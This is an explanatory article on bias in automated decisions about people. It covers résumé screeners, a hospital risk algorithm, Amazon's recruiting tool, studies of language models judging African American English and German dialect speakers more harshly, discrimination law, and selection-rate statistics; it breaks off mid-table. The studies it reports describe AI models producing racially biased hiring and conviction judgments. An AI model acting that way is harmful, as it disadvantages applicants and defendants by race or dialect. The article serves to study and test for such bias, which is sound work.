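# Bias in AI systems that decide about people: causes, tests before release, and lawsuits

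## Automated decisions about people and what counts as discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination is discrimination through software that an organisation uses to make decisions about people. Employers use AI models to sort job applications, lenders to assess borrowers, landlords to vet tenants, insurers to price policies, and public bodies to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. In each case, a model turns information about a person into a score or category, and the organisation acts on the result. Much of the law that courts now apply to these models grew out of disputes over standardised tests, which employers were giving job applicants decades before they had AI models.

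### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a payroll clerk job through an employer's careers page. A program called a parser splits her résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and degrees. A model compares these with the job description and returns a score. Older models count matching keywords, while newer ones compare the meaning of the two texts or are large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) instructed to judge the fit. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) describes the common arrangement as a single call to a model for each pair of résumé and job, with the result determining who reaches a human reviewer.

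The score has no effect until the employer attaches a rule to it. The rule may be a threshold, such as advancing everyone who scores above 0.45. It may also be a ranking, where a recruiter starts at the top of the list and stops after twenty names. With a ranking, the chance that the recruiter reads the payroll clerk's application depends on who else applied that week.

A simulation in *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) shows how much these choices affect who gets rejected. Of 1,000 simulated candidates, half were qualified. A keyword filter rejected 239 of the 500 qualified people and let through about 30 unqualified ones. A filter that compared meaning rejected only 51 qualified people but let through nearly 290 unqualified ones. Its results also changed with the cut-off. At 0.30 it passed practically everybody, while at 0.45 it passed about 850 people and rejected some 25 qualified candidates.

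Gao and Jiang compared two ways of using the same model to screen job applications. In one, a single call to the model decided. In the other, one AI agent represented the employer and another the candidate, and the two exchanged evidence before deciding. On 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs, using two agents raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Some applications that advanced under the single call failed with two agents, and no threshold on the single call recovered the applications that the two agents consistently selected. An employer therefore cannot assume that a test result obtained under one procedure holds under another, even with the same model.

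Systems differ in whether a person reviews the outcome and how much of it that person sees. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, and traced seven stages from vacancy to shortlist. An employer sends in a vacancy. An analyst at the agency turns it into filters and keywords, runs the search on TalentClue, a commercial platform, reads the resulting profiles and draws up a shortlist, from which the employer hires. A person is involved at nearly every stage, but the agency kept no record of why analysts chose particular keywords, whom the search had left out, or why some profiles made the shortlist and others did not. Analysts could correct the software's mistakes only among the people the search returned.

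### Developer and deployer

The developer, or vendor, of an AI system is the organisation that builds or sells it, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions about people. In Barcelona, the company behind TalentClue is the developer and the agency is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. Often more than two parties are involved. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) counts over 250 commercial AI tools for personnel work and describes hiring systems that employers assemble from several vendors' parts.

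The split between developer and deployer matters for testing because each has only part of what a good test needs. A developer can retrain the model and run it on any data it likes, but does not know who will apply to a given employer or where that employer will set the threshold. A deployer has the real applicants and outcomes but usually cannot inspect the model. Neither the agency nor the auditors had access to TalentClue's ranking method, the weights it gave to different signals or the results of any internal fairness tests, all of which stayed with the vendor. Components that pass tests individually can also fail when combined. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé parser that works without bias on its own but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. One can imagine a parser that often misreads the names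 of foreign universities but does little harm until a ranking model gives weight to the degree field.

When several deployers use the same system, it can reject the same person everywhere, a harm that no single deployer can detect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines employers that all screened applicants with game-based assessments from one vendor, pymetrics, which roughly half of applicants passed. If three such employers decided independently, about one applicant in eight would fail at all three (½ × ½ × ½). The study found that applicants were rejected everywhere more often than independent decisions would produce. The largest earlier study, of employers that did not share a single screening procedure, had found rates close to those expected from independent decisions.

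American employment law was written for employers who ran their own hiring, and Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that it now leaves employers responsible for tools they cannot inspect or control. The vendor's liability is less settled. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, applies to employers with fifteen or more employees, and *Title 42* of the US Code defines "employer" to include "any agent" of such an employer. A vendor may therefore be sued as an employer's agent, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an applicant alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

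### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law does not cover most unfair rejections, only those connected to certain traits. People who share one of these traits form a protected group. In the United States, Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while separate statutes cover age and disability, and others govern lending and housing. A protected group need not be a minority, and Title VII protects men and white people on the same terms as women and black people.

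Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Examples include an employer telling a screener to mark down women, or letting race be "a motivating factor" among several, in the words of *Title 42*. A business reason is no defence. The same statute forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. An employer who finds a gap between these groups therefore cannot lawfully lower the cut-off for the group that does worse.

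Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral but lacks adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The idea entered American law in 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power*. At a power station in North Carolina, the company had confined black employees to its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. It dropped that policy in 1965. By then it required a high school diploma for the better departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two standardised tests for new employees who wanted to work there. The rules applied regardless of race. But in the state's 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of black men had finished high school, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do the work well without one.

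The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place. It still ruled against Duke Power because neither requirement had a demonstrated connection to doing the jobs. The Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Employers could still use tests that measured fitness for the particular job. A résumé screener is much like Duke Power's tests. An employer buys a general tool, applies it to everyone in the same way, and may have little evidence that high scores predict good work.

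### The three steps of a claim

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A disparate impact claim has three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). To illustrate them, suppose an employer's screening tool advances 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women.

1. **The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.** Title VII sets no figure for how large the disparity must be, though federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact. In the example the women's rate is 60% of the men's. The plaintiff must also tie the gap to a specific practice, which is hard for an applicant who cannot tell whether the parser, the model or the recruiter turned her down. The statute makes some allowance for this: if she shows that the elements of the process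 cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

2. **The defendant shows a business justification.** The employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Evidence that the screener's scores predict performance in that job would help. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, puts the test for any screening device as a question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII.

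3. **The plaintiff shows a less discriminatory alternative.** Even a justified practice is unlawful if the employer refuses to adopt another that would serve its purpose with a smaller gap. For an AI system the alternative might be a different model or a different set of inputs.

How good the alternative has to be is disputed. *Ricci* describes a practice that "serves the employer's legitimate needs". The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), requires an "equally effective" one. The statute does not contain those words, so the Office adds them in square brackets when quoting it. This matters for AI models because a developer can usually train several versions that differ slightly in accuracy. On the stricter reading, a version with half the gap between men and women might fail as an alternative because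 it predicts performance slightly less well.

That opinion, of June 2026, goes much further. It holds that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued, and that disparate impact should therefore count only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume selection procedures to be job-related and require only a rational business purpose from the employer. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court found that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The concern is real, but the proposed standard is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the company was liable despite the absence of intent.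 The opinion also does not change the statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private claims and claims under state law remain.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

European and British lawyers call disparate treatment direct discrimination and disparate impact indirect discrimination. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, an employer discriminates indirectly if it applies a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage and is not "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU directives use a similar definition and require the means to be appropriate and necessary. The main difference from the American claim is that the justification stage has no third step at which the burden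 returns to the claimant. The employer has to show that the practice is proportionate, and the court weighs the aim against the harm to the group, so a less harmful way to reach the same aim counts against the employer. A screener that predicts performance could still fail this test if the gain were small and the disadvantage severe. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

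Since January 2024, the British Act has also protected some people outside the disadvantaged group. If a screening tool gives lower scores to people from a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, a neighbour of another ethnicity who suffers substantively the same disadvantage may also have a claim.

### Three meanings of "biased"

Arguments about whether a screener is biased often go wrong because "biased" means different things in statistics, ordinary speech and law. In statistics, bias is systematic error, so an estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. A model that predicts every applicant's future sales ten per cent too low is biased in this sense, although it doesn't change their ranking. In ordinary speech, bias means an unfair leaning, and the word implies blame. A recruiter who rejects graduates of a rival university is biased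 in this sense but will often have broken no discrimination law. A legal claim requires either worse treatment because of a protected trait or a disparity related to such a trait that the defendant cannot justify.

The same model can therefore be judged differently depending on whether the question is statistical bias, fairness or legal discrimination. Suppose a model's scores predict performance without systematic error for both men and women, but it advances a smaller share of women because a smaller share of the women who applied hold a certain licence. The model is statistically unbiased, but some people will call the result unfair. A plaintiff could also take the first step of a disparate impact claim, and the outcome might then depend on whether the job needs the licence.

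In the Barcelona audit, Galdón-Clavell found no statistically detectable difference between men's and women's overall outcomes across some 497,000 pairings of candidate and vacancy. But in mid-salary jobs, women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the men's rate, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The data did not include candidates' skills or work experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not test whether equally qualified women did worse. She therefore treats 0.80 as a benchmark and draws no legal conclusion from a ratio just below it. A Spanish court would still have to hear the agency's justification.

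## How biased outputs arise

A gap like the one in Barcelona can arise unintentionally. To build a scoring model, a developer collects records of past cases, chooses an outcome for the model to predict (the label), and uses software to find the combination of inputs that best predicts that outcome. The deployer then sets a cut-off and decides who acts on the scores. Bias can enter at any of these steps, and a test that finds it at one step may miss it at another.

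### The wrong target

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product. They could see its inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients, which outsiders rarely can. Their records covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, while a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

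The software did not use race, but black patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The bias arose because the developer had trained the model to predict the cost of care, as was normal in the industry, although the hospital wanted to find people who needed care. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because of difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system or the way doctors treated them. A model that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to understate black patients' needs.

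Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. (The better-known rise in their share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill.) The illness model's top group accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, against 10.5% for the cost model, though the illness model was worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a label combining health with cost removed 84% of the disparity.

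This software would have passed two common tests. The first, calibration, checks whether a given score corresponds to the same outcome in every group. When the outcome was cost, it did. In the top 5% of scores, black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The second test compares selection rates. On that test, the software would even have seemed to favour black patients, who were about 12% of the sample but nearly 18% of those above the higher cut-off. The problem showed up only when calibration was tested against illness, which requires data on illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that could identify the less biased label in this case from just 1,024 patients, but it too needs data on the alternative labels.

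### Past decisions as labels

In hiring, the easiest label to obtain is often a record of whom managers previously interviewed, hired or promoted. Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known example of how this can lead to bias. Its engineers began building programs in 2014 that rated applicants from one to five stars, according to five people familiar with the work who spoke to Reuters for Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) explains that the system had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* adds that it marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and CVs containing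 the word "women's".

Amazon dropped the project. Bias may not have been the only reason, since Arab News' version of the Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), also mentions almost random results. The account relies on unnamed insiders, so its details are less certain than those of the hospital study.

Developers usually check a model by testing how well it predicts old records held back from training, but this cannot reveal bias in the records themselves. Suppose managers hired 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 equally able women. A model that reproduces those decisions exactly scores 100% against the records, with no errors for either sex. Comparing selection rates would show the gap, but not that the women were equally able. A matched-pair test submits two cases that differ only in a signal of a protected trait. It could have caught Amazon's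 penalty if the tester had thought to add "women's" to one of the résumés. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* alleges that bias arises in a similar way there, with the vendor's tools learning from employers' existing workforces.

Replacing hiring decisions with supervisors' ratings does not necessarily help, because, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, race and gender biases affect those too.

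### Why deleting the race column does not remove race

Amazon's model could penalise graduates of women's colleges even without a column for sex. A college can be a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait.

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 past applicants from two postcodes, 500 from ethnic group A and 500 from ethnic group B. In both postcodes, its managers hired 60% of the applicants from group A and 30% of those from group B. The developer deletes the ethnicity column and trains a model on postcode alone.

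| Postcode | Group A: applicants (hired) | Group B: applicants (hired) | Hired overall | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 (240) | 100 (30) | 270 of 500 | 0.54 |
| South | 100 (60) | 400 (120) | 180 of 500 | 0.36 |

Postcode did not influence the managers' decisions. It predicts them only because it predicts ethnicity. If the firm advances everyone who scores above 0.5, all the northerners pass and all the southerners fail. As a result, 80% of group A and 20% of group B pass, a wider gap than the managers produced.

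Real models may have hundreds of inputs, and several weak proxies together can identify a group about as well as one strong one, so dropping the postcode may change little. A developer can search for proxies by training a second model to guess the protected trait from the permitted inputs. In the example, guesses based on postcode alone are right 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. This shows that postcode contains information about ethnicity, but not whether the scoring model uses that information or whether postcode also has a legitimate use. A test that swapped applicants' names would find nothing, because this model never receives the name. Comparing selection rates between groups would reveal the gap, but only if somebody kept the ethnicity data for testing after the developer removed it from the model.

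### Thin or poor data

Training reduces a model's total error, and a small group contributes little to the total. Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of 950 people from a majority and 20% of 50 people from a minority. Its overall error rate is only 2.9%. Comparing error rates by group would expose the difference, as it did with face recognition systems that performed worse on women and black people. But a small group also provides few examples to test on, so its error rate is hard to estimate. Ten errors among 50 people are compatible with a true error rate from about 11% to 33%.

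Adding more people to the data will not help if the records are worse for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a model that predicts disease risk partly from family history, which was under-reported more for black participants. A blank entry was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for them, and a model without race as an input underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of those in the top half of predicted risk under that model, and 74.4% once the model adjusted for race. Checking calibration by group can detect this error if the outcome data are sound. Race adjustment is hard to use in hiring because Title VII bans adjusting scores by race, so an employer would do better to improve the records.

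Dialect can also bias a system's outputs. According to DW, Emma Harvey of Cornell University and colleagues found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave vague or incorrect answers to people writing in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They also found that typing errors could make the answers worse. The poor answers to AAE might be due to too few examples of the dialect in the training text, or to something the model had learned about the people who use it.

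### What language models pick up from text

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, including people's opinions of each other. To look for prejudice that a model does not express openly, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a technique from research on how listeners judge accents. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with translations into standard English. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they measured how strongly a model linked the writer of each version with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy", and repeated the comparison with unpaired tweets.

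Twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, made strongly negative associations with African American English (AAE) and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Training with human feedback, in which a developer adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, made the model's direct statements about African Americans more favourable but had no significant effect on the dialect associations.

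Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 19 were less likely to call the writer of a short introduction hireable when it was in African American English (AAE), by 30 percentage points on average. But when only the names in a text differed, all 19 rated people with typically black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. For Arab names, the advantage was nearly 8 points. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. These models would therefore pass a name-swap test but fail a test that varied dialect.

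Selection rates might miss the problem too. If Törnberg's two average effects add together, they cancel out when about one black applicant in ten writes in AAE. How often applicants do so is uncertain, and the hireability result rests on only 15 pairs of constructed texts. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so the risk is probably greater where a model reads chat interviews or, as Hofmann and colleagues suggest, social media posts.

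The pattern also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested seven regional dialects and found bias in every model, in both its associations and its decisions. Labelling people as dialect speakers increased the bias, whereas the models Hofmann and colleagues tested were more positive when a prompt named African Americans openly. Developers have probably worked much harder on bias that appears when a prompt names a race than when it names a dialect, which may explain the difference.

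### Cut-offs and missing outcomes

A modest difference in scores can become a large difference in outcomes. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the cut-off is the higher-scoring group's average, 50% of that group and 38% of the lower-scoring group pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76. If the deployer raises the cut-off until only 2.3% of the higher-scoring group pass, the lower-scoring group's rate falls to 1.1% and the ratio to 0.47, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing selection rates reveals this disparity only if the tester uses the deployer's actual cut-off. The hospital in the Obermeyer study had two cut-offs, so it would have needed to test both.

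The cut-off also limits what a deployer can learn afterwards. Suppose 90% of a small group would repay a loan, but a bank's model estimates 70% from little data, and the bank requires 80%. The bank lends to none of them, so it never sees them repay, and next year's training data contain nothing to correct the estimate. A bank tends to fix estimates that are too high, because it makes the loans and sees the defaults, but errors against applicants can last for years.

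Policing decisions can also generate misleading data. Policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. If a force sends more patrols wherever the model predicts crime, its officers will record more crime there, and the next model will learn from those records.

A bank that calculates error rates and calibration only from its borrowers cannot tell how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of people below the cut-off and accept some losses, or obtain records of how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. Obermeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the hospital also had health records for patients outside the programme. They still had to check that the programme had not made enrolled patients much healthier, which would have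 distorted the comparison.

### Reviewers who follow the model

Deployers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested how well this works. In 1,526 usable trials, 528 people recruited online screened applicants for 16 occupations. Each trial offered five men: two white, two from one other racial group with equally good résumés, and one unqualified candidate who served as an attention check. Participants had four minutes to choose three. They first worked alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased (at rates taken from real models) or severely biased. The results for well-paid jobs were as follows.

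| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately anti-white | 26% | 25% |
| Severely anti-white | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted extreme bias a little and moderate bias hardly at all. The pattern was broadly the same for low-paid jobs. Even participants who thought the advice was poor moved towards it in some conditions.

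The University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link racial groups with ideas such as high status. The paper itself gives weaker support for this effect, because the interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was.

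The participants in the résumé experiment were not professional recruiters, and real recruiters with more time might do better. But the doctors in the hospital study were professionals, and they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance, while choosing the sickest patients at each score would have given 26.9%. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which draws on the résumé experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve the problem.

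A deployer can measure how a model's recommendations affect reviewers' decisions by logging each recommendation alongside the final decision and having reviewers judge some cases without seeing a recommendation. A developer who tests only the model cannot measure this effect. Final selection rates reflect the model and the reviewer together, so they cannot show which one caused a disparity.

### Settings the developer did not test

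Customers also change how a product works. One may ask a language model to score each applicant separately, while another asks it to compare two and pick the better. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used and asked for ratings on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated both tweets together, the gap between their ratings of AAE and standard English generally widened. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger than when it rated each tweet alone. Some other versions of Llama, Meta's model, showed no consistent increase, so a deployer cannot predict the result without testing.

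An attempt to fix bias can fail in the same way. The researchers retrained one Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same rating, using scores it had produced when rating tweets one at a time. The retraining narrowed the gap between the versions for half of the twelve traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but widened it for eight when the model rated them side by side.

Public bodies face this problem when they adopt each other's tools. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Insurer Classification* examines an algorithm that classifies children's emergency visits as non-urgent, which affects doctors' pay for those visits. The study modelled Virginia's payment policy using patients from several other states. But each state that uses the algorithm appears to apply its output differently, so a disparity under one state's rules may be larger, smaller or absent under another's.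 A matched-pair test or a comparison of selection rates can find such differences only if the deployer runs it with its own prompt, cut-off and payment rules instead of the vendor's default version.

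## Comparing selection rates between groups

The oldest and most common test for discrimination in selection compares the share of applicants in each group who received the favourable outcome. A tester can calculate these shares without access to the model, by counting how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. The arithmetic is the same whether a written exam, a recruiter or a language model made the selection.

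### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 240 from group A and 112 from group B. A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied, which is 40% for group A and 28% for group B. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.70.

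- Group A's selection rate: 240 / 600 = 40%
- Group B's selection rate: 112 / 400 = 28%
- Group B's impact ratio: 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

The four-fifths rule sets the benchmark for this ratio at 0.8. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The tool in the example fails the rule, and would have had to advance 16 more people from group B to pass. Under the Guidelines, a gap small enough to pass can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

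The Guidelines require an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact to produce evidence that the process is valid, which can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study correlating scores with job performance.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. In the example, the tool rejected 60% of group A and 72% of group B. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.83, which looks like a pass. The choice matters even more when most people are accepted. If a landlord's screening tool accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another, the impact ratio is 0.84, although people in the second group are four times as likely to be rejected.

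### Whether the Guidelines still stand

As of early December 2026, the Guidelines still appear to be in force, but the federal government is trying to withdraw them. In its June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that they were "still in effect today" but concluded that they were unlawful. One of its arguments is that the rules bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice, because employers must validate a procedure only if it has an adverse impact, and they often cannot tell whether it does without comparing groups. That is a fair description of the test, but measuring results by race is different from changing them because of race, which the Supreme Court found unlawful in *Ricci*.

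The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since removed references to the Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring rules, but still requires employment practices to be job-related. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC expected in July to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. A separate proposal would end the record-keeping requirements. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December.

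Rescinding the Guidelines would not repeal disparate impact, which is in the statute, and according to the EEOC's own summary, it would not affect how other agencies apply them. Testers would probably keep using 0.8 as a benchmark because no other figure is as widely known.

### Significance tests

Even a tool that treated two groups identically would rarely select exactly the same share of each. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For large samples, testers usually calculate the two-proportion z statistic:

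z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the size of gap to expect from chance. In the example, p is 352 / 1,000, or 0.352, so the standard error is 0.031. Dividing the gap of 0.12 by the standard error gives a z of about 3.9. If the tool had no tendency to favour either group, a gap that large would occur about once in 10,000 times.

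Researchers conventionally call a result significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time by chance alone. American courts use a similar standard. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance a doubtful explanation.

These cases show that the impact ratio and the z statistic can lead to different conclusions. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data.

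| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z | Range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 of 600 | 112 of 400 | 0.70 | 3.9 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 240 of 600 | 128 of 400 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 0.67 to 0.95 |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.19 to 1.86 |
| 20,000 of 50,000 | 19,000 of 50,000 | 0.95 | 6.5 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

With ten applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.60 means very little, because one more selection from group B would raise it to 0.80. For samples this small, testers use Fisher's exact test, which counts every way the same number of selections could have fallen between the groups. Here it gives a 65% probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Twenty applicants are too few to reveal anything but an extreme bias, so this result is not evidence that the tool is fair.

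With 50,000 applicants in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for even a two-point gap. For a given gap, the z statistic grows with the number of applicants, so a large employer will find significant differences in almost every comparison, including some that many people would consider trivial. Whether the two-point gap is trivial is a matter of judgement. It is small as a ratio, but another 1,000 people from group B would have advanced if the group had been selected at group A's rate.

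The confidence interval gives more information than either number alone. In the main example, it shows that the tool almost certainly selects group B at a lower rate, but it doesn't show whether the underlying ratio is below 0.8.

All these formulas assume that each application is independent. If one person applies for 50 jobs and the same model rejects the same résumé each time, a tester who counts 50 rejections will get a z statistic that is too large. The tester can avoid this by counting each person once or by using a method that accounts for repeat applicants.

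### Tools that return scores

Vendors often have to test a tool before any deployer has chosen a cut-off, so there are no selections to count. One solution is to treat everyone who scores above the median as selected and then calculate the impact ratio as usual. New York City's audit rule does this for scored tools. But few employers with hundreds of applicants advance half of them, so the ratio may be different at the cut-off an employer actually uses.

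Another measure is the standardised mean difference, usually written d, which expresses the gap between two groups' average scores in units of the typical spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and s combines s₁ and s₂. If group A averages 62 points, group B averages 56 and both have a standard deviation of 15, d is 0.4. When scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a tester can convert d into an impact ratio at any cut-off. A d of 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.69 when half of group A pass and 0.46 when 10% pass.

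Real scores may not be so regular. Suppose both groups average 60, but the standard deviation is 15 in group A and 10 in group B. Then d is zero, and equal shares of both groups score above the median. But with a cut-off of 80, group A's pass rate is 9.1% and group B's is only 2.3%, a ratio of 0.25. A vendor that holds the scores can calculate the ratio at many cut-offs, which is safer than publishing a single average.

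### Who counts as an applicant

Reasonable people can choose different denominators for a selection rate. Suppose the job in the main example requires a licence that 60 applicants in group A and 120 in group B do not have, and the tool rejects all of them. Among licensed applicants, it advanced 240 of 540 from group A and 112 of 280 from group B. Counting only these applicants raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.90, and the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. Most of the disparity came from the licence requirement. The narrower pool gives a better picture of the rest of the tool if the job needs the licence. Otherwise, it hides the practice that a plaintiff should challenge.

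The choice of comparison group can decide a case. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban school district near St Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the wider area, but 5.7% without the city of St Louis. At 15.4%, about 62 of the new hires would be expected to be black, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. At 5.7%, the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which comparison was right.

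A tester must also decide which stage of the process to measure. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates for promotion and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white candidates. Under the Guidelines, an employer looks first at the process as a whole, and Connecticut's process would have passed. But the Supreme Court held that the overall result was no defence to a claim by candidates who had failed the exam. An employer with an AI screener therefore needs figures for the screening stage as well as for final hires.

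Comparing selection rates at any stage leaves out people who never entered the data. If an employer's advertisement reaches mostly men, the few women who see it may pass the screener at the same rate as the men, making the ratio of selection rates 1.

### Pooling jobs and splitting groups

Combining several jobs can create a disparity that exists in none of them. The figures in the main example could have come from two jobs:

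| Job | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
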